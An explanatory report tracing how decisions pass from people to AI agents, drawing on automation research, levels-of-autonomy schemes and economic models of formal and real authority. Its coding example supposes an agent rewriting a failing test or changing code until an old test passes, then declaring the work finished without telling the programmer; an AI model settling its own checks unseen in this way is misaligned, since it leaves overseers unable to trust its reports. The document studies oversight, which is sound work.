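# How Decision-Making Passes from People to AI Agents as the Agents Grow More Capable

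## What it means to share decisions with an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes many steps, using tools, towards a goal a person has set. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent can also edit files, run programs and work across several applications, choosing each step based on the result of the last. When a person works with an agent, each makes some of the decisions. A party's decision share is the fraction of the meaningful decisions it makes. Autopilots and industrial control systems were making decisions that people used to make long before language models existed. In the mid-2020s, machines became able to do more of an ordinary job, such as writing software, between one human instruction and the next.

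*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent", even among the leading companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, focuses on the result, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, focuses on who picks the method, describing language models "maintaining control over how they accomplish tasks". For a February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic chose a definition that is easier to check, an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This ambiguity causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which some participants misjudged when they had to take over, and some hesitated to send an instruction at all because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

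### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. (Tests are short programs that check whether the main program does what it should.) According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent would probably run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, find the source files involved, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The programmer doesn't have to name any files or commands, and a bigger job can take dozens of actions.

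Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divides the decisions in such a session into planning and execution. Planning decisions are about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as finished. Execution decisions are about how to carry out the plan, such as which file to change or which command to run. Here the programmer made one planning decision, to repair the tests now and leave other work for later, and the agent made all the execution decisions.

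But four words leave a good deal of planning undecided. Suppose one test fails because the test is out of date and the program is fine. The agent chooses an approach when it either rewrites the test or changes the program until the old test passes. If it then stops as soon as every test passes, it has also decided what counts as finished. The programmer may never learn that either question came up. So although people tend to plan and agents tend to execute, an agent will fill in whatever planning a person leaves out.

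### Four things people call control

A programmer who says she was in control of that session might mean that she set the goal, made the decisions, approved them, or could have stopped the agent, and some of these can easily be true while others are false.

A person can set an agent's goal and still settle very few of the later choices. Many agents can issue a permission prompt, a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. This gives the person a veto over the agent's proposal. The person sees the action the agent has chosen, but usually not the alternatives it passed over. Under automatic approval, the agent acts without a person approving each action, with or without an automated check.

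A Claude Code user can press Esc at any moment to stop the agent, and can reverse file edits because the program keeps snapshots. Anthropic notes that these snapshots do not cover changes to remote databases or live deployments, so stopping the agent late may not help there. Human oversight is a person's ability to notice, understand, and stop or correct what an agent does. A stop key is not enough for this, because a user who has not noticed a problem has no reason to press it.

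In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) treat authority in research as specific to each action. One participant can have the authority to generate a hypothesis, another to choose it for study, a third to authorise the experiment and a fourth to halt it. A "critic" agent, for example, may find a flaw but have no power to stop the work.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts such differences into five roles for the user, ordered from least to most agent autonomy. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator splits the planning and the tasks with it, a consultant gives feedback on its plans, an approver signs off on particular actions, and an observer watches with an off switch. Near-total delegation, in which the person gives a broad goal and the agent makes almost every later decision, sits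 at the observer's end. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, not as how capable it is, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before every action. Any growth in the share of decisions that agents make therefore depends partly on how people design them.

A person can also carry out an action without deciding on it. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a maze game in which a language model and a person each steer a figure towards the same target, and only one figure moves per turn. On each turn, the model can move its own figure, give the person the move with a recommended direction, or give the person the move and leave the direction open. Across four models and 480 games, no model began a game by leaving the direction open. When the models involved the person, they recommended a direction,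 which the person could override before making the move. The mazes were tiny and the human players were four of the paper's authors, so this is more an illustration than a finding about people in general. It does show how a log could record a lot of human activity even when people made few of the decisions.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They open with the example of a company, where shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Somebody at each level could refuse, but they mostly don't, because the people below know more and overruling them without that knowledge could make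 things worse.

A programmer who must approve a long code change written by an AI agent holds formal authority over it. If she can follow the change and would reject a bad one, she also holds real authority. If she only skims it before approving, real authority has passed to the agent, even though she keeps formal authority. This shift does not necessarily cause harm. Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output or proposal when it is wrong, so approving a correct change after skimming it is not over-reliance.

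Zheng and colleagues argue that a person's approval is meaningful only if that person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. They add that whoever controls which options reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without having any right to approve it. For example, an agent that presents two designs out of a possible ten has already made much of the choice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the narrower point that keeping the final choice over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself establish control over the action the output carries out.

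### Feeling in charge and making a difference

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's own actions, and through them events in the world, the sense of agency. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* points out that it comes in degrees. Researchers can measure it indirectly, because people perceive the time between a voluntary act and its effect as shorter than it is. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight-simulator experiment that used this measure. Participants had to resolve a conflict alarm by choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it, and the experimenters tested four levels of automation. The more the machine did, the longer the delay seemed, which suggests that participants felt less in control.

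However, outside cues and inference can produce an "illusory" sense of agency, according to *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* reports an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. Someone choosing from many options provided by an agent may therefore feel strongly in control, even though the agent mostly determined the decision by selecting those options.

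Measuring a person's actual influence requires a different test, which is whether the outcome would have changed if they had chosen otherwise. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, discuss an earlier formula based on this idea. It scores a participant 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for that participant's choice to become decisive. In a two-to-one vote, each member of the majority scores 1. In a three-to-nil vote, each voter scores 1/2, because one other voter would have to switch first.

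Applied to a permission prompt, the formula gives an odd answer. Had the person clicked no, the action would not have happened, so every click is decisive and scores 1. Yet a person who always clicks yes has no effect on anything. What matters over many cases is whether the person's choices ever depart from the machine's, and Douer and Meyer's own measure picks this up. In its simplest form it is

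H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's verdict and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the part of the uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the machine's verdict is known. It is 0 for someone who always follows the machine and 1 for someone whose choices have nothing to do with it. It does not fall in a straight line between the two. If both answers are equally common, a person who agrees with the machine 90% of the time scores about 47%, and one who agrees 99% of the time scores about 8%.

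Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 students playing factory inspectors. The students judged from a rectangle's length whether an item was defective, while a classifier showed a red or green light. For students with a hard version of the task and an accurate classifier, the best strategy would have given them a 12% share of the influence. Their actual share was 46%, and they did worse than if they had always followed the light. More human influence is therefore not always better, at least when the person and the machine are working toward the same goal.

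The best human share changes when the person and the machine have different priorities. If a classifier is tuned to let almost no defects through, and so flags most sound items, the best human share in the model is 73%, even though the person is no better at telling defective items from sound ones than before. The person's role is to correct the machine's priorities, which in an agent's work happens mostly in planning decisions.

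The students also rated their own contribution, and the ratings followed their measured influence fairly well. This is somewhat reassuring, but the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a programmer who approves an agent's change may never find out what would have happened if she had refused. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed.

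### What a share counts

A decision share can also mislead when the total number of decisions changes. In an invented example, a person and an agent build a small program together. The person makes seven of the ten planning decisions and two of the ten execution decisions. (These proportions are close to the averages Anthropic measured in real coding sessions.) The person's share is therefore nine decisions of 20, or 45%. They then switch to a more capable agent that can run for much longer on one instruction. The planning goes as before, but the execution now involves 100 decisions, of which the agent makes 98. The person's share falls to nine of 110, or about 8%, even though the person makes as many decisions as before.

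| Invented example | First agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person's planning decisions | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Person's execution decisions | 2 of 10 | 2 of 100 |
| Person's decisions in all | 9 of 20 | 9 of 110 |
| Person's share, each decision counting once | 45% | 8% |
| Person's share, each planning decision counting ten times | 65% | 36% |

The person's share has dropped from 45% to 8%, although she still makes the same nine decisions. Someone who stays with the first agent but stops planning, keeping only the two execution decisions, makes two of 20 decisions, or 10%. That is slightly higher than the first person's 8%, even though the second person has handed over every decision about what to build.

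The result also depends on what counts as one decision. If an analyst counts every ten of the agent's execution choices as one, its 98 decisions become about ten, and the person's share rises back to roughly 41%. Zheng and colleagues hold that the right level of detail depends on the purpose of the analysis. That is reasonable, but it means that two studies can report very different shares for the same work.

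Decisions also differ in their stakes. Counting each planning decision ten times, as in the last row of the table, makes the fall smaller, but the factor of ten is arbitrary. Some high-stakes decisions also fall outside planning. Deleting a database is an execution decision, and it can matter more than everything else in the session. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility among the properties of a task that should govern how freely anyone delegates it. No standard set of weights exists, so it is safer to report planning and execution separately and to give the counts along with the percentages.

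Even an accurate measure of how many decisions the person and the agent each make does not show whether they divide the work well. In the maze game of Li and colleagues, the three strong models involved the person on about 80% of opening moves when the person was nearer the target, and almost never otherwise. The weakest model, which finished only 22% of mazes alone, asked for help on most turns wherever the person stood, so its high rate of human involvement mostly reflected its difficulty with the mazes.

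The invented example doesn't show where the 90 extra execution decisions came from. They may be new decisions, part of work that nobody would have attempted without the better agent. Or the programmer may once have made them herself, typing code by hand outside any session that a researcher could count, and has now handed them over. The human share falls in both cases, so the percentage alone doesn't show whether people are handing over decisions, agents are creating new ones, or both.

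## Findings from automated cockpits and control rooms, 1951 to 2020

In aviation and heavy industry, engineers usually decided in advance which jobs to give a machine, so the handover of decisions is easier to trace there than in a programmer's daily work. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a person used to do. Researchers have studied for seventy years how to choose which jobs to automate and how this affects the people who do the remaining ones.

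### Fitts's list

In 1951 a team led by the psychologist Paul Fitts wrote a report on air traffic control for a committee of the US National Research Council. In a short comparison of people and machines, the team judged that people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once.

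Read literally, the list assigns each function to people or machines, whichever does it better. But it compared people with the machines of 1951, and this rule reserves nothing for people. Once a machine overtakes people at a function, that function passes to the machine, and it returns only if people overtake the machine again. Machines have improved far faster than people, so the human share of any fixed set of functions shrinks. The 1951 list assigned pattern recognition and the recall of relevant facts to people, and computers now do both well.

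The rule was hard to apply even before machines got that good. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* quotes Price, who observed in 1985 that the method needs large amounts of data on human performance, matched to the conditions of each new design. Such data, he wrote, "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

The rule also compares people and machines one function at a time, so it does not account for the possibility that taking one function away from people makes them worse at another.

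### Levels and stages of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a 1978 report on controlling underwater robots. Fully autonomous robots were not available, and Sheridan and Verplank thought the most reliable course was to add modest computer assistance to remotely steered vehicles. They proposed a ten-level scale to describe the range from full human control to none. Later papers usually print a shortened version, which is roughly as follows.

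| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
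| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

A coding agent's permission prompt is at level 5, where the work stops if the person does nothing. Level 6 reverses that default, so an inattentive person lets the work continue. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person finds out. The scale therefore mixes the power to decide with access to information, and it provides no basis for treating its steps as equal in size.

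A single number also describes automation poorly when a machine does a lot of one part of a job and little of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and giving each stage its own level of automation. In a hospital, for example, one device might flag a patient's abnormal signs, a second might combine them into a diagnosis, a third might recommend a treatment, and an automatic pump might deliver the drug. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor, or do the opposite.

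The 2000 model also changed the test for whether to automate. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer has to consider how a proposed system will affect its users. A machine that passes Fitts's test because it performs a function better than people could still be rejected because of those effects. They proposed checking four things first: mental workload, situation awareness (a person's grasp of what the system is doing and is likely to do next), complacency, and loss of skill. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

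### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had made much of the case for that change 17 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with chemical plants, power stations and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that a designer may see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system, and when it goes wrong he takes over or calls someone who can.

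Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a novice again. When he takes over, he may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction. He is also probably taking over because something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than normal running.

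Bainbridge thought that the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades without use. People recall easily what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators who were "riding on their skills", and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Researchers now raise a similar concern about people who learn their trade with AI.

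Even a skilled operator needs time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time, and so acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where almost nothing happened. Engineers therefore add automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

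Bainbridge's last point about monitoring would hold even for an operator who never tired or lost his skill. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

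This last step does not always follow, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A person who could not have designed a bridge can see that it has collapsed, and a programmer can run a program she could not have written. The argument applies where the only way to check a decision is to make it again, or where a mistake shows up too late to correct.

Bainbridge offered remedies, most of them expensive. If a plant costs little to stop, it can shut itself down when something fails. Operators can control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate faults nobody has anticipated. Where people must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because an automatic controller that keeps compensating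 for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Her paper is a short argument based on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It concerns processes that keep moving while the operator thinks. She ended by remarking that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A programmer reviewing an agent's changes often has no such pressure. Even so, almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the technology had become faster and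 more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Monitoring a reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. Their volunteers, who were not pilots, used a simplified flight simulation in which they kept a moving target centred and managed the fuel supply. An automatic system monitored a set of engine gauges and corrected most abnormal readings, and the volunteers were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

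For some volunteers, the system's reliability stayed constant at either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching about a third of the faults it missed, while people with the changeable one were catching about four-fifths. Constant reliability seems to have led people to stop checking the system, even when the rate was only about 56%.

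In a second experiment the volunteers had only the gauges to watch. They caught the faults very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. This complicates Bainbridge's premise about vigilance, because people in these sessions could monitor a machine well, and they stopped when they had other work to do. Stopping is partly sensible, since watching gauges that the machine already monitors usually gains nothing. It is also how people tend to use automation, which they adopt to free themselves for other work.

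The experiments probably understate the problem for very reliable machines. The better version of the automatic system still missed one fault in eight, so the volunteers had regular reminders that it could fail, while an airline pilot may go years without such a reminder.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to test whether the harm grows as machines do more. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. One system counted as more automated than another if it had a higher level at the same stage, covered a later stage, or both.

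In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues explain the hypothesis with a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." Their example is software that helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but cause more trouble when it fails.

To combine such different experiments, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each one and calculated Kendall's tau, which shows how closely two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

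| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first row shows the firmest result. The drop in performance after a failure was also statistically significant, the drop in situation awareness was barely significant, and the drop in workload fell just short of significance. Tau measures the direction and consistency of a trend but not its size, so these figures don't show how much worse people did after a failure.

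The trade-off appeared strongest in six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also chose the action. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, and so cope better when they have to work alone. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever manual recovery matters.

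The −0.90 figure has become influential, but it deserves some caution. Going by the individual results in the meta-analysis, only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. It is plausible that choosing is the critical boundary, but there is much less evidence for this than for the general trend.

A trade-off of this kind doesn't mean that people should automate less. Suppose that more automation saves an amount g each time it works and adds a cost c each time it fails, and that it fails with probability p. It pays on average when

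(1 − p)g > pc, or equivalently p < g/(g + c)

If a failure does 50 times as much harm as a success does good, automation is worthwhile as long as it fails less than once in 51 times, or about 2%. A more reliable machine fails less often, so the case for handing over more decisions gets stronger even if each failure does more damage. This is one reason the machine's share tends to grow. But if Bainbridge was right, the harm from each failure rises as people lose practice, and they lose practice fastest with machines that rarely fail.

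### The objection from realistic control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that these findings applied to professionals. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. In those four, more automation improved routine performance once, worsened it once and made no difference twice. Three of the four measured situation awareness and found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested people after a failure, and it also found no effect. This is too little evidence to show whether the findings apply to professionals.

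Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator with different amounts of computer help. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, although the meta-analysis implied it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

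Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the computer system that guided the crews kept working. They were not surprised that a working assistant would help, or at least not hurt, people dealing with a broken valve. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. Situation awareness was measured by asking operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect.

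In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) acknowledged that the crews' ratings of how hard it was to keep up with the procedures did fit the lumberjack hypothesis. The critics, Wickens and colleagues, thought these ratings deserved more weight. The ratings are a reason for concern, although how much control people feel they have is an uncertain guide to what they can do.

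Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The critics have the better case about the 2020 experiment itself, because an experiment must include a failure to test what happens when automation fails. But evidence on professionals remained scarce, and other nuclear research has not settled the question. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures and found that, as the meta-analysis predicts, higher automation came with better performance and less workload but lower situation awareness.

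The slides also describe a project in which Jamieson and Skraaning tried to work out from simulator records how automated six realistic scenarios had been. They counted automatic and manual actions, added up how long each lasted, and combined the figures in several ways. Depending on the formula, they could classify the scenarios in almost any way. This more basic problem also affects decision shares, and it suggests that "more automation" may have a clear meaning only when an experimenter has built two versions of one system.

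Practitioners have also had trouble with levels of automation. The FAA included a table of levels in its 2003 standard, but a US working group reported in 2013 that several airlines had written levels into their policies and later dropped them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't form a scale from less to more automation. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the stages-and-levels model, arguing that both simpler and more detailed versions could answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

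One remaining dispute is over what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses aviation incidents to argue that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, a faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it was designed to do at landing, and the crew noticed the loss of speed too late. Under a narrow definition only the altimeter failed, although from the crew's point of view the automation did. An experiment that simulates failure only by switching a system off would miss accidents like this one.

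If trained crews turn out to escape the trade-off, that would fit Bainbridge's argument that people in highly automated jobs need more training than anyone else. Nuclear operators are licensed and practise emergencies in simulators. Most people who supervise a coding agent have had no such preparation, and in that respect they are closer to the students in the laboratory experiments.

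## Why people who may decide stop deciding, 1997 to 2025

Operators sometimes stop checking a machine because their attention lapses. They may also stop because checking takes time and rarely changes anything. In 1997 Aghion and Tirole, the economists who distinguished formal from real authority, modeled this second reason mathematically. Their model describes a boss and an employee, but much of it applies to a person and an AI agent.

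### A boss, an employee and a choice of projects

In the model, a boss and an employee must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither would pick a project blindly. Each can investigate, which reveals either everything or nothing. The boss has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and she can raise E by working harder. The employee has probability e of learning the same.

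If the boss finds out, she takes the project she likes best, whatever the employee recommends. If only the employee finds out, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because following an informed recommendation is better for her than doing nothing. The employee then has real authority, although the boss could still refuse.

The employee may prefer a project because it is less work or better for his career. In the simplest version of the model, only two projects are worth considering. One is worth B to the boss and the other nothing, and α is the probability that the employee's favourite is also hers.

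Now replace the boss with a person and the employee with an AI agent. On average, the person gains

EB + (1 − E)eαB − cE²/2

The first term covers the cases where she finds the best option herself. The second covers the cases where she doesn't but the agent does, and the agent's preferred option suits her. The third is the cost of her effort. Aghion and Tirole do not specify a formula for this cost, so this version uses a simple one, in which the cost rises with c and each extra unit of effort adds more than the last.

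Suppose she raises E slightly. Each extra case that she settles herself brings her B, but she gives up αeB on average, because the agent would often have found a suitable option anyway. The extra effort costs cE. She should stop where the gain equals the cost, (1 − αe)B = cE, which gives

E = (1 − αe)B/c

Her optimal effort therefore depends on how much she would add to what the agent achieves without her. When αe is close to 1, she would add almost nothing.

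### What happens as the agent improves

The table compares three agents of increasing ability when B/c = 1 and α = 0.9, which means the agent's favoured option suits the person nine times in ten. A decision is informed if the person or the agent has found out what the options are worth. In the last column, α is really 0.6, but the person still believes it is 0.9 and works accordingly.

| Agent's chance of finding out (e) | Person's chance (E) | Agent's share of informed decisions | Unsuitable agent decisions per 100, α = 0.9 | The same, if α is really 0.6 |
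|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 29% | 2 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 79% | 7 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 89% | 9 | 35 |

The person keeps every formal right, yet the agent's share rises from 29% to 89%. She also benefits from stepping back, as her average gain, net of her effort, rises from 0.60B with the weakest agent to 0.90B with the best. Real authority can pass to an agent even if the person is never lazy, tired or deceived.

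However, her effort would fall to zero only if the agent always found the answer and always favoured the option that was best for her. With α at 0.9, E stays above 0.1 however capable the agent becomes, because its favoured option is wrong for her one time in ten.

The last column shows the effect of misplaced trust. If α is really 0.6, the best agent makes about 35 unsuitable decisions in 100, although the person expected about 9. With the weakest agent, the same mistake raises the number only from about 2 to 9. Misjudging an agent's aims does more damage when the agent is more capable, because the person leaves more decisions to it.

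Correcting her belief would solve only part of the problem. If she knew that α was 0.6, she would raise E from 0.11 to 0.41, but about 24 decisions in 100 would still be unsuitable. Avoiding those would take more effort than it is worth to her.

Even with misplaced trust, she gains more from the best agent (0.63B) than from the weakest (0.53B), because an unsuitable option is worth nothing to her but does no harm. If each unsuitable decision unexpectedly did her more than about 0.4B of harm, she would be better off with the weakest agent.

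### Small stakes, many agents and short deadlines

A person has less reason to check a decision that matters less to her, even if the agent is no better. If a decision is worth a fifth as much, so that B/c is 0.2, her best effort with the middle agent falls from 0.19 to 0.04. This fits people's tendency to keep planning decisions and hand over execution decisions, as long as the planning decisions matter more to them. Aghion and Tirole similarly expect bosses to delegate decisions that matter little to them and keep those they know well from experience.

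Supervising several agents at once also reduces the checking each one gets. In the model, the cost of a boss's effort depends on her total effort across all her employees. With the quadratic cost used here, a person with m agents should put effort of (1 − αe)B/(cm) into each. With four of the weakest agents, E would be 0.14 for each, and the agents would make 76% of the informed decisions, almost the same share as one agent with e = 0.9. People can lose about as much real authority by running several weak agents in parallel as by switching to a much better one.

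Aghion and Tirole study deadlines by imagining a product that earns money only until a rival replaces it, so each day the boss spends checking an employee's proposal costs a day's profit. The shorter the product's life, the less she checks. If she trusts the employee enough, she approves the proposal without looking at it.

They also consider an arrangement in which the employee acts without asking and the boss can reverse the decision afterwards. Reversing it also hurts the boss, so she does it only when the wrong choice would hurt her more, and she lets some decisions stand even though she knows they are wrong. A programmer is in the same position when she dislikes how an agent has built a feature but keeps it because rebuilding would take all afternoon.

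### Keeping authority from a better AI

In the model so far, the person who checks the work also benefits from it. In a company, the checker is often an employee with his own interests. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to a firm that must give the final decision to either a human worker or an AI. The AI searches without effort and, when it finds the option the firm prefers, proposes it. The worker has his own preferences and finds investigating tiring.

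If the AI has the final decision, the worker's findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so he has less reason to look. Giving him the final decision makes him try harder, but he then sometimes picks the option he prefers over the one the firm prefers.

Their formulas show when this is worth doing. Suppose the worker's favourite option gives the firm 90% of the value of the firm's own favourite, and the firm's favourite gives the worker half the value of the worker's own favourite. Suppose also the worker's effort has a simple quadratic cost.

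| AI's chance of finding the best option | Firm's result if the worker decides | Firm's result if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% of the maximum | 72.5% |
| 99% | 94% | 99% |

The firm does better to leave the decision with the worker when it has the weaker AI, because the worker's extra effort is worth more than the AI's better-aligned choices, but it loses money by doing so when it has the stronger AI. In this example, the AI should always decide once its success rate reaches 90%, which is the share of the value that the worker's own choice would deliver. The case for withholding authority from the AI to keep people trying therefore weakens as the AI improves.

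The firm may also prefer an AI that is worse than the best available. In the same example, the firm gets 90% of the maximum with no AI. If it gives the final decision to an AI that succeeds 44% of the time, it gets 72%, and the AI has to succeed about 89% of the time for the firm to get 90% again. This result generously assumes that a worker without an AI investigates thoroughly enough to always find his best option. If the worker were less diligent, the firm would have less to lose by giving the decision to an AI.

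Athey and colleagues describe four kinds of AI that a firm might want. Replacement AI takes over the decision, and augmentation AI helps a worker who still makes it. Unreliable AI makes the final decision but performs worse than the technology allows, so that the worker stays alert. Antagonistic AI makes recommendations that the worker dislikes, which gives him a reason to find something better himself. The last two are mostly of theoretical interest, but they show how far a firm might have to go in designing AI that preserves human effort.

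### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether better AI makes people try less. It began with a model in which a person can either accept a machine's verdict or make the effort to find out the truth. Suppose checking is worth the effort only when the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A person who gets a verdict that is 85% likely to be right will check it and always reach the right answer. A person who gets one that is 92% likely to be right will accept it and be wrong 8% of the time, so the better machine leads to worse decisions.

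That reversal happens only if the person's own checks are perfect, or at least much more accurate than the machine. If those checks were right only 88% of the time, moving from the first machine to the second would be an improvement.

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide, based only on mathematical ability, whether to interview each applicant. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

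He randomly assigned them to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right, and then 32 more without feedback. The results below cover those last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. They are adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

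| AI's accuracy | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

The recruiters followed the AI more often when it was more accurate, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's model. They all had the same formal authority, but a better AI effectively made more of the decisions.

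The experiment is better known for the claim that people do worse with a better AI, but it supports that claim only weakly. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* (2026) calls the results "clear and striking", but the difference between 75% and 74% accuracy could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, the weaker AI raised the average score by 0.29 points and the stronger one by 0.08, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Some of that difference may reflect how confident the recruiters were rather than how well they decided.

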